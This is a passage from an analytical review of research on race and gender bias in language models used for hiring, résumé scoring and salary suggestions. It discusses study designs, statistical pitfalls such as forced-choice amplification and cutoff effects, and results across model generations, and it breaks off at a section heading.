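Neither of the Llama 2 models in the table showed a similar pattern with the same wording, so this is probably a quirk of one old model and one phrase. Still, it shows that cancellation happens in practice and can hide how a model treats White women.

### How a forced choice enlarges a preference

Suppose a model assesses seven candidates at 7.0 out of 10 and an eighth at 7.1. This difference would not matter if the model were rating each candidate separately, but it can determine the result when the model has to pick one.

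How much the eighth candidate's higher score matters depends on how random the choice is. A standard formula makes each candidate's chance of selection proportional to exp(score ÷ τ), where a larger τ (tau) means a more random choice. With τ at 1, she is chosen 13.6% of the time, barely above the even share of 12.5%. With τ at 0.05, she is chosen 51% of the time and each of the others 7%. As τ approaches zero, her chance of selection approaches 100%. The scores are the same throughout, so a researcher can't tell from a large gap in selections whether the model scored the candidates very differently.

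In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two résumés for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked them to choose a candidate. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favored women. When the models rated the same résumés one at a time from 1 to 10, women still scored higher on average, but the difference was under a tenth of a standard deviation and was not statistically significant for any individual model. Choosing between candidates turned a negligible difference in ratings into a gap of nearly 14 percentage points. Rozado varied only gender, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage differed between women of different races.

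*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) used hiring prompts designed to give one candidate a 50% chance of selection. In many of these prompts, GPT-4 chose that candidate either almost every time or almost never.

The gaps are still real, because an employer who lets a model choose between two finalists will get the gap from the forced choice, even if the model rates them almost identically. But a 14-point gap in choices does not mean there is a 14-point difference in how the model values men and women, or that software which scores applicants separately and passes everyone above a threshold will show the same gap.

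The design has other limits. Selection shares must add up to 100%, so Hispanic women's share can fall either because the model rates White women higher or because it rates Hispanic women lower, and the shares don't show which. A group's result also depends on who else is on the list. And when the candidates have equal qualifications, the experiment can't show how much better a Black woman's résumé would need to be to overcome the model's preference. Nghiem and colleagues' hiring test is the most extreme case because the model was given only names, so its choice had to depend on the names or their order.

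### The candidate's place in the list

In Rozado's experiment, the order of the résumés mattered more than gender. The models chose the first résumé 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 favored it by more than chance would explain. The other model preferred the second. Rozado showed each pair twice with the names swapped, so the order effect couldn't have created the preference for women. But when an employer lists applicants once, alphabetically or by date, their position could affect which one the model picks.

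A strong position effect can also hide a preference. If a model always picks whoever comes first, showing it every pair in both orders gives each candidate half the wins. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the preferences of language models, interprets this behavior as a way of expressing indifference when the model has to choose. It supports this interpretation with the finding that averaging the two orders made a model's other choices easier to predict.

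Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, think that indifference is only part of the explanation. They had models compare pairs of résumés, and pairs of paint colors, at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At temperature zero, a model might pick whichever option came first. With more randomness and many repetitions, it sometimes picked one option clearly more often, whatever the order. In one pair, it chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other. Yin and colleagues call such a preference fragile because it is real but the order can override it.

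The evidence comes from three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, but it is enough to show that a 50–50 result doesn't always mean indifference. When a man competed with a woman, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in the favored position 92.8% of the time. That position was first for the strongest résumés and second for the rest. Across the three models, nearly all the candidates who won from the other position were women.

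Individual names can also affect the choice. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 trials, though both names suggest a White man.

### Newer models

The preference for White names in the 2024 experiments may not have lasted. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favored White applicants and men, while most later models favored Black applicants and women or showed no gap. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) also found an advantage for women and Black candidates across 29 models and 177 occupations. These results are averages by race and by gender, so they don't show how Black women fare compared with White women or Black men.

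A second study by Rozado (2026), *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between two people for promotions, mortgages, university places and other benefits. The models chose women 56.4% of the time. In a separate experiment on ethnicity, they chose White candidates very slightly less often than others, but this difference disappeared when names were the only clue to ethnicity. Like the first study, this one never varied gender and ethnicity together, so its averages could hide effects that cancel out.

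*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), from Singapore, is the closest thing to a repeat of the 2024 experiments on newer models. It tested 18 models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on résumés without names. The résumés signalled eight combined groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and White men and women) through languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. Each résumé competed against a neutral version that left these details out. The model saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie, which counted as half a win. Unlike the older designs, this one doesn't force the model to choose between résumés it rates equally, and one group's gain isn't automatically another's loss.

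Chinese men did best, with an average rank of 1.3 out of eight, and Indian candidates did worst, at about 6.6. Men ranked above women among Chinese and White candidates, but below them among Malay and Indian candidates. The gaps were moderate, with the win rates of the best and worst groups differing by about 6.5 points in a typical model.

The ethnic differences are easier to interpret than the gender ones. In a further test, Tan and colleagues changed only the languages on the résumé, and all four models tested picked the version with Mandarin most often, although no job called for it. The gap between the best and worst versions ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 points. They used activities to suggest gender, however. A Chinese man might have led a robotics club and built computers, while a Chinese woman made pottery or baked pastries. A model that prefers the robotics club may be responding to gender,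 or to a hobby that looks useful for an engineering job.

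## Experiments in which a model rates one application at a time

When a model scores each application separately, researchers can measure the gap between two groups in points, which they can't do by counting how often each group wins a comparison. If they also submit the application without a name, they can check whether the model raises one group's scores or lowers the other's.

Ratings can also fail to reveal a model's preferences, because models tend to reuse a few round numbers. Candidates with equal or nearly equal scores may still fare differently when the model has to pick one, as in Rozado's experiment.

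### Higher scores for women, lower scores for Black men

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 about 361,000 invented résumés, one at a time with a job title, and had it score each from 0 to 100. (This is a different team from the An and colleagues who studied acceptance emails.) To build the résumés, An, Huang and colleagues drew work histories, education and skills at random from 25,000 real résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They gave each résumé a name suggesting a Black or White man or woman. The résumés differed in more than the name, but each group had about 90,000 of them, so differences in quality should average out.

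The table compares each group with White men, after adjusting for the content of the résumés. The last column shows the results if an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, which about 35% of applicants did.

| Group | Score compared with White men | Acceptance rate compared with White men |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 percentage points |
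| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 percentage points |

Women score higher than men by 0.682 points among Black applicants (0.379 + 0.303) and by 0.223 among White applicants, so the interaction contrast is 0.459. Black women score 0.379 points above White men, but would score 0.080 below them if the effects of race and gender were additive.

Averages by race hide most of the difference between Black and White applicants of the same gender. Black applicants scored only 0.074 points lower than White applicants overall, a gap that chance could plausibly explain. But Black women scored 0.156 points higher than White women, and Black men scored 0.303 points lower than White men. In the same study, An, Huang and colleagues also grouped women and Black men together as "minority" candidates. This comparison is even more misleading, because the group scored 0.099 points higher than White men even though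 Black men scored lower.

A gap of 0.3 on a 100-point scale can matter because it may reflect larger drops for a few applicants. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so the average can move by 0.3 if about 6% of Black men's résumés drop by five points, some of them from 80 to 75, and the rest stay the same.

The pattern held when the researchers added a full job advertisement to the prompt, with or without an equal opportunity statement. Women also scored higher in jobs with many women and in jobs with few. The penalty for Black men seemed larger for applicants from Florida, Georgia and Texas than for those from California and New York. An, Huang and colleagues consider this only suggestive because they tested just five states.

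For the version published in *PNAS Nexus*, An, Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The biases changed acceptance rates by about 1 to 3 percentage points. All five models scored women higher, according to the researchers' summary for the economics website VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). It is less certain how many penalized Black men, because the summary says both "most models" and all five, while the journal abstract says "many".

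Black women came first here, although double jeopardy predicts that they will come last. The subordinate male target hypothesis fits the results better, because the racial penalty fell only on men. Wilson and Caliskan's rankings, in which Black men lost every test against White men, are also consistent with it. However, the hypothesis attributes the pattern to rivalry between groups of men, and a model has no such motive of its own. An, Huang and colleagues suggest that the models have absorbed stereotypes about Black men in particular. Intersectional invisibility could explain why those stereotypes don't affect Black women, but it doesn't obviously explain why Black women score higher than White women.

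### Real applications for teaching jobs

Résumés assembled at random are simpler than real ones. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) used real applications to a large public school district in Texas. They obtained the files through a public records request and kept those of the 801 applicants who had both a résumé and a recorded interview.

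The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of gender and race (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White). They changed the applicant's name, pronouns and any title such as "Ms.", and replaced the applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities. The models read the job description, the résumé and a transcript of the interview. They then summarized the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, rated professionalism, experience and fit, and finally gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

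The models slightly favored women over men and non-White applicants over White ones. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, an earlier version that covered eight models, Gaebler and colleagues found smaller racial gaps in the two models from the French company Mistral. GPT-3.5 still showed the overall pattern when they left out the interviews, when they replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, and when they told the model to follow federal guidelines on discrimination.

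These gaps are small compared with the randomness in a model's answers. Gaebler and colleagues report in their supplement that ratings of the same application varied by around half a point on the five-point scale in pilot tests. The experiment was large enough to detect average gaps of a tenth of a point. For a single applicant, random variation probably affects the rating more than the name does. Over thousands of applicants, the random variation averages out, but the effect of the name remains.

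The researchers created all eight combined groups, but their analysis estimates one effect for gender and one for each race, with no interaction between race and gender. It therefore can't show whether Black men shared in the advantage for Black applicants. The results from An, Huang and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they did.

Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, had GPT-3.5 rate résumés under 32 names, four for each of the same eight groups, and then write résumés for the same names. The ratings reflected some stereotypes, but the written résumés showed them more clearly. GPT-3.5 gave women less experience and gave Asian and Hispanic people signs of being immigrants, such as foreign education or non-native English. A Hispanic woman who asks such a model to invent a sample résumé could get one that reflects both stereotypes.

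### Whether the model can judge résumés

Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI services that were free to the public in mid-2025, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Some offered both a fast and a slower model, for a total of 13 models. Webster wrote a strong résumé for a finance director, a reasonable one for a human resources (HR) manager and a weak one for a senior executive in fraud prevention. Each model scored each résumé from 1 to 100 under Black, Hispanic and White names, and again with the name removed.

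The biases differed in direction. Webster found three significant interactions between race and gender in Google's two Gemini models. The table shows how far each group's average score was from the score of the same résumé without a name. The last column compares the gender gap among Black candidates with the gap among White candidates.

| Model and résumé | Black women | Black men | Hispanic women | Hispanic men | White women | White men | Interaction contrast |
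|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HR | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.8 | −3.3 | −5.4 | −14.9 | −10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, fraud | −20.8 | −18.8 | −23.8 | −17.1 | −8.3 | −21.4 | −15.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HR | +2.0 | −6.4 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +1.8 | −1.6 | +5.0 |

Flash scored the fraud résumé lower with any name than without one, but the drop was much smaller for White women than for any other group. On the HR résumé, Flash penalized White men most, while Pro penalized Black men most. The interaction contrast for that résumé has opposite signs in the two models, although both come from the same company.

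These interactions are weak evidence, and Webster labels them exploratory. Testing 13 models on three résumés meant 39 tests, so chance alone would produce about two significant results. Each combined group also had only three first names. Webster's appendix lists two more interactions, for Grok, but these must be errors because Grok gave every version of those two résumés the same score.

On average across all 39 results, women scored higher than men of their own race, by about 0.6 points among Black and Hispanic candidates and 1.4 points among White candidates. This agrees with An, Huang and colleagues about women, but here White men had the lowest average score, 1.9 points below the résumés without names.

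Effect sizes can exaggerate these gaps. The largest in the audit was a penalty of 6.9 standard deviations for White men, from the faster model in Mistral's Le Chat. The gap was a moderate 6.3 points out of 100, but the standard deviation was very small because the model gave these men almost the same score every time.

Webster then submitted the résumés without names for the wrong jobs, to test whether the models scored suitable candidates higher than unsuitable ones. For the HR job, ChatGPT's faster model gave the HR résumé 83, the fraud résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24. Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89.

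In another test, the models scored two résumés from service workers who had applied to be finance director. One was well written but irrelevant. The other was full of financial terms used nonsensically, such as a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital. ChatGPT's faster model gave both résumés 10. Grok gave the first 15 and the second 92, so it could reject an irrelevant résumé, but not one filled with financial vocabulary.

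Grok treated all six groups identically on the finance and HR résumés, so it would have done well in an audit that measured only bias. But a model that gives almost everyone 92 can't treat groups differently, and its scores are no use for choosing between applicants. Webster calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality". A model that can tell applicants apart may still treat groups unequally. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave both service workers 10, and it had some of the largest gaps between groups.

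### A reversal between model generations

Gao and colleagues asked models to decide whether an applicant should go on to a phone interview, yes or no, instead of giving a score. They used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. To measure the race gap, they gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a White name. They used twice as many pairs per model to measure the gender gap in 13 of the models.

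The table shows seven of the models. A positive number means the model favored White applicants or men, and a negative number means it favored Black applicants or women.

| Model | Release | Race gap in points | Gender gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
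| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Even GPT-3.5 gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of the race pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it accepted only the White applicant 953 times and only the Black applicant 443 times. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White applicants, and none of the 12 tested for gender significantly favored men.

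The result for later models is convincing because it holds across eight companies. The claim that they reversed an older bias depends on GPT-3.5 alone, the only model in the study from before 2024. GPT-3.5 also tended to pick White names in forced choices, which supports the claim about race. The claim about gender is doubtful because An, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored women higher, as did Gaebler and colleagues, who used a version from January 2024.

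Differences between the tasks may explain part of this conflict. GPT-3.5 approved 91% of the applicants in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so the gap they found is in who avoided rejection near the bottom of the pool, whereas An, Huang and colleagues used a cutoff of 80, which the top third of applicants reached.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' attempts to correct bias during post-training (the training that shapes how a model answers) first pushed models toward favoring minority applicants and later toward neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, but GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, does not, because it was the newest model in the study and had the second-largest gap in favor of Black applicants.

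The study reports only race gaps and gender gaps, despite creating all four combined groups. Two averages can still reveal one comparison between combined groups. If all four groups are the same size, the interaction cancels out and

White men's rate − Black women's rate = race gap + gender gap.

In the scores from An, Huang and colleagues, the gender and race gaps add up almost exactly to the gap between Black women and White men. Women scored 0.452 points higher than men, and Black applicants scored 0.074 points lower than White applicants. Together, these gaps would put Black women 0.378 points above White men, and the reported difference is 0.379. If Gao and colleagues' race test used men's and women's names equally, GPT-3.5 accepted White men about 4 percentage points more often than Black women, while Claude 3 Haiku accepted Black women about 6 percentage points more often than White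 men.

The published gaps don't show how GPT-3.5 treated Black women compared with Black men or with White women. The gaps would be the same whether it accepted Black women as often as Black men or almost 4 percentage points less often.

An overall gap in favor of Black applicants could also include a penalty for Black men. GPT-4o-mini's advantage of about 0.6 points could be the average of an acceptance rate 2 points higher for Black women than for White women and one 0.8 points lower for Black men than for White men. These two figures are hypothetical, but An, Huang and colleagues measured gaps in the same directions in GPT-3.5.

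### How a cutoff turns small gaps into unequal selection

An employer who uses scores usually has to set a cutoff. A small difference in average score changes the outcome only for applicants near the cutoff, so its effect depends on how many applicants score close to it. In An, Huang and colleagues' results at a cutoff of 80, each tenth of a point in average score changed the acceptance rate by roughly half a percentage point.

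How high the employer sets the cutoff score also matters. Suppose two groups' scores follow the same bell curve, except that the second group's average is a tenth of a standard deviation lower. The table shows the effect of raising the cutoff.

| Accepted from first group | Accepted from second group | Difference | Second rate ÷ first rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46.0% | 4.0 points | 0.92 |
| 5% | 4.05% | 0.95 points | 0.81 |
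| 1% | 0.76% | 0.24 points | 0.76 |

The bias in the scores is the same in every row. The difference in percentage points shrinks because the employer accepts fewer people, but the ratio of the acceptance rates falls until it fails the four-fifths rule. In An, Huang and colleagues' experiment, by a rough calculation, about 36.3% of Black women and 33.2% of Black men met the cutoff of 80. That ratio, 0.91, passes the rule, but a stricter cutoff might produce one that fails.

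Gaebler and colleagues also found that hiring rates differed by a few percentage points when they changed only the signs of race and gender, and that the differences were largest at the highest cutoffs.

The models also rated the applications under the applicants' real identities. With a cutoff of 5, the top rating, GPT-3.5 selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. With a cutoff of 4, it selected White applicants more often, and with a cutoff of 3 there was almost no gap. The estimates are imprecise, but the direction of the racial gap seemed to depend on the cutoff. Almost all of the 11 models would have failed the four-fifths rule at some cutoff. Claude Instant, an early Anthropic model, gave no Black or Hispanic applicant a 5.

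These last gaps don't isolate the effect of a name, because the real applicants may have differed in experience and skill. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the applications changed the selection ratios very little. Even then, Gaebler and colleagues could predict an applicant's race and gender accurately from the remaining text.

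## Pay offers for eight race and gender groups

In the second half of their 2024 paper, Nghiem and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 how much pay to offer job candidates, using the same 320 first names as in their hiring test. They emphasized the low offers for non-White women, especially Hispanic women. Their appendix partly supports this emphasis, but it also shows that, of all the groups, White women were offered less than White men in the most occupations.

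Both models are now several generations old. GPT-3.5's training data ends in September 2021, and Meta released Llama 3 in early 2024. Researchers have since tested the pay that newer models suggest. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) used full résumés, while *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) used requests for advice and found that men still got higher figures.

### Two ways to ask for a salary

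In the first test, the only personal detail the model saw was the candidate's name. The researchers told the model that it was a hiring manager and that the candidate had applied for a certain job and met the minimum qualifications. The model had to reply with only an annual salary in dollars. The researchers ran every combination of 320 names and 28 occupations twice, for a total of 17,920 prompts per model.

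The second test added a biography of 80 to 120 words. For each occupation, the researchers took ten men's and ten women's biographies from a public collection. They had another model, GPT-4o, remove the names and change "he" and "she" to "they", then checked all 560 results by hand. They ran every biography under all 320 names twice on each of the two models, which made 716,800 prompts.

Some biographies describe more impressive people, who should get higher offers whatever their names. To account for this, the researchers used a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that gives each biography its own baseline salary. The model estimates how far offers under Black women's names, for example, are above or below offers under White men's names for the same biography. The researchers expressed that difference as a percentage of White men's average offer.

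This method handles differences between biographies well but does not account for differences between names. Each group had 40 names, and each name appeared with all 20 biographies in an occupation. A few unusual names could therefore shift a group's average across many biographies, so the significance tests overstate how certain the results are for other names.

### Smaller gaps with a biography

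With names alone, Llama 3 offered men and women significantly different salaries in 12 of the 28 occupations, and it offered women less in 11 of them. GPT-3.5 offered significantly different salaries in only four, and it offered women more in three of those (attorney, DJ and physician). In the occupations with a significant difference, the average gap was 3.75% for Llama 3 and 1.13% for GPT-3.5.

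White men did best in these tests, which varied only the candidate's first name. GPT-3.5's offers to the eight groups differed significantly in nine occupations, and White men got the highest offer in all nine. Llama 3 favored them in nine of ten occupations. Its widest gap was for surgeons, where White men's offers were 13.29% above the average for all candidates and Black women's were 10.24% below it. White men's offers were therefore 26% higher than Black women's.

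When the prompts included biographies, White men's lead over Black women in Llama 3's pay offers to surgeons fell to about 5%. The average gender gap, again counting only statistically significant gaps, fell to 1.17% for Llama 3 and 0.73% for GPT-3.5. This makes sense, because a biography is a better basis for a salary than a name. However, more occupations showed gaps, at least partly because the second test had 20 times as many answers and could detect smaller differences.

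The gender gap in GPT-3.5's pay offers to attorneys also changed direction. It had offered women more when it saw only their names, but with biographies it offered White women 1.1% less than White men, and Hispanic women 0.6% less.

### Which women got less

Nghiem and colleagues compared each group's pay offers with those for White men in every occupation, using the offers with biographies. The table counts the occupations in which each model offered a group significantly less or more than White men.

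| Group | GPT-3.5: less | GPT-3.5: more | Llama 3: less | Llama 3: more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 19 | 0 | 16 | 3 |
| Black women | 6 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Hispanic women | 11 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| Asian women | 13 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| Black men | 1 | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| Hispanic men | 5 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Asian men | 7 | 3 | 9 | 5 |

Seven groups and 28 occupations make 196 comparisons per model, so about ten would be significant by chance. GPT-3.5 had 107 significant differences and Llama 3 had 119, more than chance alone can explain.

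The results for non-White women differ too much by race to be grouped together. GPT-3.5 offered Black women more than White men in nine occupations and less in six, but it offered Asian women less than White men in 13. Llama 3 offered Black women more than White men in about as many occupations as it offered them less, while Hispanic women fared much worse by this count.

Each model also offered Black men more than White men in 16 occupations. Yet An, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored Black men's résumés below White men's, so a group that gets lower scores doesn't necessarily get lower salary offers. Both models chose White women most often in the hiring test but offered them less than White men in most occupations. Nghiem and colleagues suggest that post-training may have caused this mismatch, but they didn't test the idea.

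Counts also don't show how large each gap is. GPT-3.5 offered Hispanic women 8.0% more than White men as rappers and 4.9% more as models. In all other occupations with a significant difference, its offers to Hispanic women ranged from 1.1% less to 0.9% more. Black and Asian women also got their largest premiums for these two jobs.

When the researchers averaged the offers across occupations, Hispanic women received the lowest or second-lowest offers from both models, with and without biographies. With biographies, though, White women seem to have received lower offers than Hispanic women. By a rough average of the published gaps, counting non-significant ones as zero, GPT-3.5 offered White women 0.5% less than White men and Hispanic women 0.2% more. Llama 3 offered White women 0.8% less than White men and Hispanic women 0.4% less. The evidence that Hispanic women received the lowest offers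 is therefore stronger for the name-only test than for the more realistic test with biographies.

### Why eight groups show a wider gap than two

According to the paper's summary, offers to women and men with identical biographies differed by up to 1.8%, and offers to groups combining race and gender differed by up to 5%. The widest gap among eight groups will usually be larger than the gap between two, even if race and gender don't interact, so the increase alone doesn't show bias that the gender comparison missed.

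One reason is chance. If a model treated all eight groups alike, their average offers would differ only by random error, and the gap between the highest and lowest would typically be about 2.8 times the standard error of one group's average. The averages for all women and all men each combine four groups, which halves their standard error, so the gap between them would typically be only about 0.6 times the standard error of one group's average. The widest gap among the eight groups would then be about five times the gender gap, even without bias. Most of the gaps in this study are too large to be due to chance, but a ratio of 5 to 1.8 is not surprising in itself.

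The other reason is that race and gender penalties combine into a larger gap. Calculations from the appendix show that, with biographies, Llama 3 offered women surgeons about 2.6% less than men, more than the stated maximum of 1.8%. The widest gap among the eight groups was 4.9%, between White men and Hispanic women. White women got 3.7% less than White men, and Hispanic men got 2.3% less. If those two penalties simply added, Hispanic women would get 6.0% less, which is 1.1 points more than the actual gap.

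The same calculation works for Black women wherever the appendix gives all the figures. Each percentage in the table is the difference from White men's average offer in the same occupation.

| Occupation and model | White women | Black men | Black women if the effects add | Black women, actual | Interaction contrast, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon, Llama 3 | −3.7% | −1.8% | −5.5% | −4.8% | +0.7 |
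| Accountant, Llama 3 | −4.4% | +3.4% | −1.0% | +1.5% | +2.5 |
| Dentist, Llama 3 | −4.0% | +1.8% | −2.2% | −0.8% | +1.4 |
| Composer, GPT-3.5 | −1.0% | +0.9% | −0.1% | +0.6% | +0.7 |
| Filmmaker, GPT-3.5 | −0.5% | +1.6% | +1.1% | +0.6% | −0.5 |

The appendix reports only significant gaps, but these allow 37 such calculations across both models and the three non-White groups. The contrast is positive in 34, so a woman's name usually lowered a non-White candidate's offer by less than it lowered a White candidate's. The largest exception is Llama 3's offers to rappers, where White women got 4.5% more than White men but Asian women got 5.8% less.

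This count probably exaggerates the pattern. Some of the contrasts are small enough to be rounding errors, and the calculation is possible only where White women's gap was significant, which tends to select occupations where they did badly. But these offers give little evidence that the models penalized non-White women beyond the separate effects of race and gender. Black, Hispanic and Asian women were still offered less than White men in many occupations, including some of the best paid.

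### Comparison with American earnings

Nghiem and colleagues compared the models' offers with median annual earnings in 2022, from the American Community Survey run by the US Census Bureau.

| Group | Men | Women | Women's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | $68,677 | $54,453 | $14,224 (20.7%) |
| Black | $50,001 | $44,131 | $5,870 (11.7%) |
| Hispanic | $47,103 | $40,664 | $6,439 (13.7%) |
| Asian | $83,743 | $66,693 | $17,050 (20.4%) |

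The gap in median earnings between Asian men, who earn the most, and Hispanic women, who earn the least, is 63% of White men's median. The corresponding range in the models' average offers never exceeded 5%.

The earnings figures don't adjust for occupation or education, while the experiment gave all eight groups the same jobs and biographies, so comparing the two doesn't show that the models are twelve times fairer than employers. A comparison within occupations is somewhat closer. In the survey, women earned less than men in 13 of 16 occupations, and the gap averaged about 13%, regardless of which sex earned more. The models' average gap was about 1% or less. But the survey figures don't compare men and women with the same experience, so we can't tell from them how much of the 13% comes from unequal treatment.

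The gender gap in earnings is narrower among Black and Hispanic workers than among White workers, and most of the interaction contrasts in the models' offers show the same pattern. The models may have learned this pattern from text about pay. However, neither model gave the highest average offer to Asian men, who earn the most in the United States.

The median offers to women and men were almost identical, and the researchers found a gap only when they compared means. This suggests that the gap came from larger differences for some candidates.

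The choice of model affected pay offers more than the choice of name did. With biographies, Llama 3's average offers were 21.9% higher than GPT-3.5's. For White men as psychologists, Llama 3 offered $124,762 and GPT-3.5 offered $95,538. If an employer uses the same model for everyone, this difference affects all its candidates, while the gaps between names leave some of them worse off than others.

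### What a small percentage costs

Llama 3 offered Hispanic women 1.3% less than White men as teachers, when both had the same biography. White men's average offer was $70,269, so the difference is about $913 in the first year. If both teachers get a 3% raise every year, the gap grows with their salaries, and over 40 years it adds up to

$913 × (1.03⁴⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.03 ≈ $69,000.

That is almost a full year of the starting salary, even though the percentage gap looks trivial. The sum depends heavily on assuming that later pay builds on the first offer. If the teacher moves after five years to an employer who ignores her old salary when setting her pay, she loses about $4,900.

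### Job offers in a broader test

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) conclude more starkly in *What's in a Name?* that Black women's names lead to the worst outcomes. They tested requests for advice about a named person, including what salary to offer a new employee, what to offer for a secondhand bicycle, how likely someone is to win a chess match or an election, and how high a young athlete will rank.

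The requests covered 14 situations at three levels of detail, for a total of 42 prompt templates. Salinas and colleagues used 40 names, ten each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. They gave every Black candidate the surname Washington and every White candidate the surname Becker. They ran each template with each name 100 times, which produced 168,000 answers from their main model.

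That model was an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched as a preview in November 2023. According to a comment under OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* (2026), the company shut it off in March 2026. The researchers also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Mistral Large and Google's PaLM 2.

The overall ranking, with White men first and Black women last, averages every situation except sports, so it includes some very large gaps unrelated to employment. When the user gave no details about a bicycle, GPT-4 suggested an opening offer of $226 to a White man, $86 to a Black man, $81 to a White woman and $61 to a Black woman. A woman's name lowered the offer by $145 for a White seller and $25 for a Black seller, so Black women received the lowest offer without any extra penalty for being both Black and a woman. For a car, GPT-4 suggested about $19,200 for White men and about $16,400 for both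 Black men and Black women.

The job offers are less uniform. The prompts asked for an initial salary offer from a mid-size firm hiring a security guard, a software developer or a lawyer. The table gives GPT-4's average offers to lawyers.

| Details besides the name and job | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $82,485 | $79,785 | $83,950 | $79,375 |
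| Age and experience | $71,715 | $66,960 | $70,085 | $64,370 |
| Age, experience and previous salary | $128,785 | $129,460 | $129,195 | $129,730 |

With no other details given, Black men got the highest offer, and Black women were offered only $410 less than White women. With age and experience added, Black women were offered $7,345, or 10%, less than White men. The gender gap among White candidates accounts for $4,755 of this and the race gap among men for $1,630. The remaining $960 is the interaction between race and gender, which is not quite distinguishable from zero, based on a rough calculation from the published margins of error.

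The results also varied by job. When GPT-4 had no details about the candidates, it made its lowest offers to Black women for security guard jobs and to White women for software developer jobs. White men got the highest offer in none of the three jobs.

The other models came closer to the study's overall ranking. Across five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral Large), Black women got the lowest offer in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and job when the prompt gave no details, though some of these were near ties. White men got the highest offer in eight. Mistral Large had the largest penalty, offering Black women 14% less than White men as lawyers, but for security guards it offered Black women the most and White men the least. An employer who uses a model for low-paid jobs might therefore see no penalty for Black women, even if the same model offers them much less than White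 men as lawyers.

These results don't always agree with those of Nghiem and colleagues, even for the same model. In their name-only test, GPT-3.5 offered women attorneys more than men, but in the closest test here it offered women lawyers about $1,800 less. The two studies used different names and wording, and either difference could have reversed the gap.

### Adding a previous salary

Details about a candidate's age and experience didn't reliably reduce the gaps, and for lawyers they widened the gap between White men and Black women. Salinas and colleagues reduced the gaps much more by telling GPT-4 what the candidate had earned before. The highest and lowest offers among the four groups then differed by less than 1% in all three jobs, and women lawyers got slightly higher offers than men.

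Numbers had a similar effect in most of the other situations. When the prompt included an estimated market value, GPT-4's suggested offers for a bicycle, a car or a house were nearly the same for every group. A city council election was an exception. Without any figures, GPT-4 gave Black and White candidates the same 43% chance of winning. When told that the candidate had raised $300,000, GPT-4 gave White candidates a 52% chance and Black candidates 45%.

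Even if a model ignores names, it can carry existing pay gaps into its salary offers. The researchers gave every candidate for a job the same previous salary, and GPT-4's average offers were only about 1% to 5% above it, whatever the name. Real candidates have different previous salaries, and those differences may reflect past discrimination. If a White man earned $65,000 in his last job and a Black woman earned $60,000 for the same work, a model that follows previous salaries this closely would offer her about $5,000 less, even without considering their names.

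## Pay estimates from fuller résumés and advice to job seekers

Nghiem and colleagues changed only a first name in their pay experiments, but a real résumé can reveal race and gender in many other places. Later studies use fuller résumés, and some test what models advise applicants to ask for. Only one of them, *Before a Human Reads the Name*, published in November 2026, tests every combination of race and gender. The others vary gender alone or change several attributes at once, so they can't show how race and gender interact.

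### Twelve versions of each résumé

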